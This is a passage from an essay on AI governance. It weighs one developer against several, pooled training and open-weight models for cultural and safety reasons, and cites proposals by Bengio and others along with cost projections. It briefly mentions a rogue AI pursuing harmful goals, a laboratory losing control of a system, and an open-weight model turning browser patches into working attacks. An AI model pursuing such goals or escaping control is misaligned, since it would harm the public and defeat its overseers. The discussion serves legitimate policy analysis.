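The average is the same, but separate developers make it very unlikely that everyone gets a faulty model at once. This is an advantage for culture because if nine AI tutors wrote good Burmese and the tenth did not, its users could see that the fault was avoidable. With only one tutor, they might mistake the fault for a limit of the technology.

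The last row is a strong argument against having several developers when one mistake can harm the whole world. If one developer has a 10 per cent chance of releasing a system that helps terrorists make a pandemic virus, the chance that at least one of ten equally careful developers will do so is 65 per cent (1 − 0.9^10). Most cultural mistakes harm only the people who use the faulty model, so the same arithmetic supports having many developers for culture but few for safety.

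Developers train on much the same text and their models often resemble one another, so their errors are not independent. If ten developers' models each went wrong 10 per cent of the time, and 8 of those 10 percentage points came from a fault in text they all used, all ten would go wrong together about 8 per cent of the time. Having several developers protects against shared faults only if they choose their data separately.

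In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, Bengio calls for non-profit laboratories in several democracies to work on AI that could defend people against a rogue AI, meaning one that pursues harmful goals. His central aim is to avoid a single point of failure and an excessive concentration of power. If one laboratory lost control of a system, or one member country ceased to be a democracy, the others would have AI of similar strength. Governments would provide most of the money, but the laboratories would be independent of them. An umbrella organisation would set safety rules and might pool computing power. The laboratories would share their progress with each other and keep dangerous findings from everyone else.

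Whether this makes several laboratories safer than one depends on how well defence works. A good AI might stop a cyberattack by a rogue one, but it could not undo the spread of a virus. The network would also give thieves more targets. Bengio designed it for defence, so its cultural benefits would be a by-product. Laboratories in India, Brazil and Germany might well collect different texts and write different specifications, but constantly sharing methods would tend to make their models more alike.

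### The value of an alternative

A country that can switch to another developer gets better terms even if it never switches. Suppose the leading model is worth 100 points a year to Slovenia's schools, before subtracting any harm to Slovene culture, and the best alternative is harmless and worth 85. Slovenia will switch if the leading model does more than 15 points of harm, so a developer that wants to keep the contract has to keep the harm below that. If the only alternative is a harmless small model worth 20, Slovenia has to accept as much as 80 points of harm.

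An alternative supplier from any country could give Slovenia bargaining power, and the first good one provides most of the benefit. A further supplier worth 87 points would lower the harm Slovenia has to tolerate only from 15 to 13. Bargaining power is therefore a reason to have a few independent developers rather than one for every nation. A shared developer could give Slovenia enforceable rights instead, but the members would have to renegotiate those rights from time to time, and a country with no other supplier would be in a poor position to do so.

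Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are currently the main alternative for countries without a leading developer. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because it had run out of computing capacity. Once Moonshot had released the weights, a ministry with enough computers could run the model itself and would no longer have to wait for Moonshot to add capacity.

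*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) advised middle-sized countries against relying on open models, which it put more than six months behind closed ones, although only about three months behind in some capabilities. More recent figures are closer to the lower estimate. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, matched a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The true gap could be larger, because companies may have stronger unreleased models.

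A country that distrusts Chinese models' treatment of politics has fewer options. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's measure. Even so, a model three or six months behind is a very good substitute for most schools and ministries.

Abecassis and colleagues also worry that licences can forbid some uses, and that security agencies may stop companies from publishing weights once models become dangerous enough. A country would keep the copies it already had, but they would soon be out of date. The security concern is reasonable, because nobody can recall published weights after discovering that a model has a dangerous ability. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* described how the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

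Under MAGIC, nobody else could lawfully train new models at this level. Copies of Kimi would still run, but they would fall further behind each year, which would weaken Slovenia's bargaining position.

### What one centre does better

The strongest reason for a single developer is that it would have more time to test its models. Bengio warns that commercial or national pressure could start an arms race in which safety comes second. Going by Raschka's figures, if a leading company stopped for a year to test its models while others kept their pace, models that anybody can download would catch up with it in about three months. A single developer could take the whole year without losing its lead to a lawful rival. It might still hurry, because its member governments would want new medicines and economic growth. Several laboratories could also wait under a common rule, but each would have to trust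 the others to keep to it.

Abecassis and colleagues explain that the cost of running a model grows with the number of people who use it, while the cost of training it does not. They started from an estimate of 480 million dollars for the most expensive training run of 2025 and multiplied it by 2.4 for each later year. This gives 1.1 billion dollars for a leading run in 2026 and 6.6 billion in 2028. They project that the leading computer cluster will cost 20.6 billion dollars by 2028. The training figures exclude staff costs and cover a single run, although a leading company may carry out several a year. They warn that the method has significant limitations.

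If ten countries each paid for a leading training run in 2028 and spent another 100 million dollars each on local post-training, they would pay 67 billion dollars in total. If they shared one run, they would pay 7.6 billion, or 760 million each. Most of the saving comes from the first few partners, since ten countries that share a run each avoid 90 per cent of its cost, and a hundred would each avoid 99 per cent. Saving money is therefore a good reason to pool training but a much weaker reason to accept a worldwide monopoly.

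Abecassis and colleagues, including Bengio, recommend a partnership between countries that have good researchers and some computing power, but too little to keep up alone. Members would pool computers, data and staff at a few core sites. One option is to train base models together, which companies in each country would then adapt through post-training. The plan is mostly about security and economic strength, though they also cite the values built into foreign models as a reason to act.

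This partnership would compete with American and Chinese companies, not replace them. It would start far behind. In October 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. The partnership would also depend on American chips. Abecassis and colleagues note that 87 of the 100 most cited researchers in machine learning come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, but that figure includes people who left for American companies and may not want to return.

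One supplier can also serve people who live very differently. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of the narrowing effect of chatbots to their design, in which a single confident voice delivers a finished answer. The paper proposes showing the user several personas side by side, each with its own outlook, and notes that the same model usually produces them all. The woman in Tbilisi might read answers from the personas of a priest, a doctor and a daughter who had faced the same choice.

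This proposal is based on a review of earlier work, and Ghosh and colleagues call for tests with real users. They also cite evidence that a model can drift noticeably from its assigned persona within about eight exchanges. Still, several voices from one model may expose a person to more disagreement than several companies' assistants that all give much the same advice.

### Five arrangements compared

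The costs below use the projection that a leading training run in 2028 will cost 6.6 billion dollars. In pooled base training, the members own the base model and help choose its data, whereas a licensee takes what the developer offers.

| Arrangement | Who sets the values | What a country can change | Cost of training | Safety risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer with API access | The developer and those who govern it | Prompts, local texts and small advisory models | One run, $6.6 billion | Few places for theft or accidents, but one fault reaches everyone |
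| One developer that licenses weights | The developer for the base model, each country after that | Everything after base training | One run, plus local post-training | Each copy is another target for thieves, and retraining can remove safeguards |
| Pooled base training, separate national post-training | Members together for the base model, each country after that | Everything after base training, with a say in the data | One run shared by the members, plus local post-training | As with licensing, plus more racing if the partnership competes with other developers |
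| Several international laboratories | Each laboratory, within common rules | Which laboratory to use, and whatever that laboratory allows | Several runs, with some shared computers | More places for accidents, but other laboratories may contain one that fails |
| Full national development | Each state | Everything it can afford to change | One run per country | The most developers to inspect and the strongest pressure to race |

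API access from one developer is compatible with Berlin's pluralism if every country can set its own defaults. It meets Pettit's standard only if a court or tribunal can stop the developer from changing or withdrawing a model at will. Licensing the weights lets a country keep the model it already has, but the developer could refuse to license the next one.

National development meets all four further claims for the countries that can pay for it. For Slovenia, a single leading training run in 2028 would cost more than 6 per cent of annual GDP. Most small countries would still use somebody else's model, and the world would have more developers racing one another.

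Most countries could get more of what they might want on cultural grounds by training a base model together and post-training it separately than by any other arrangement they could afford. Each country would write its own specification, keep its own copy of the model and run its own experiments. They would all inherit any fault in the shared base model, so members with small languages would need a guaranteed say in the training data. Two or three such partnerships, each with its own data, would reduce that risk and give every country another partnership it could join.

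All this depends on whether many governments can safely hold the weights of the most advanced models. If they cannot, post-training would have to happen on the partnership's own computers, and members would again need its permission to use the result. A few independent laboratories would then protect culture better, because a country that one laboratory refused could turn to another. But they would also bring back some of the racing and the added risk of accidents that a single developer is meant to prevent.
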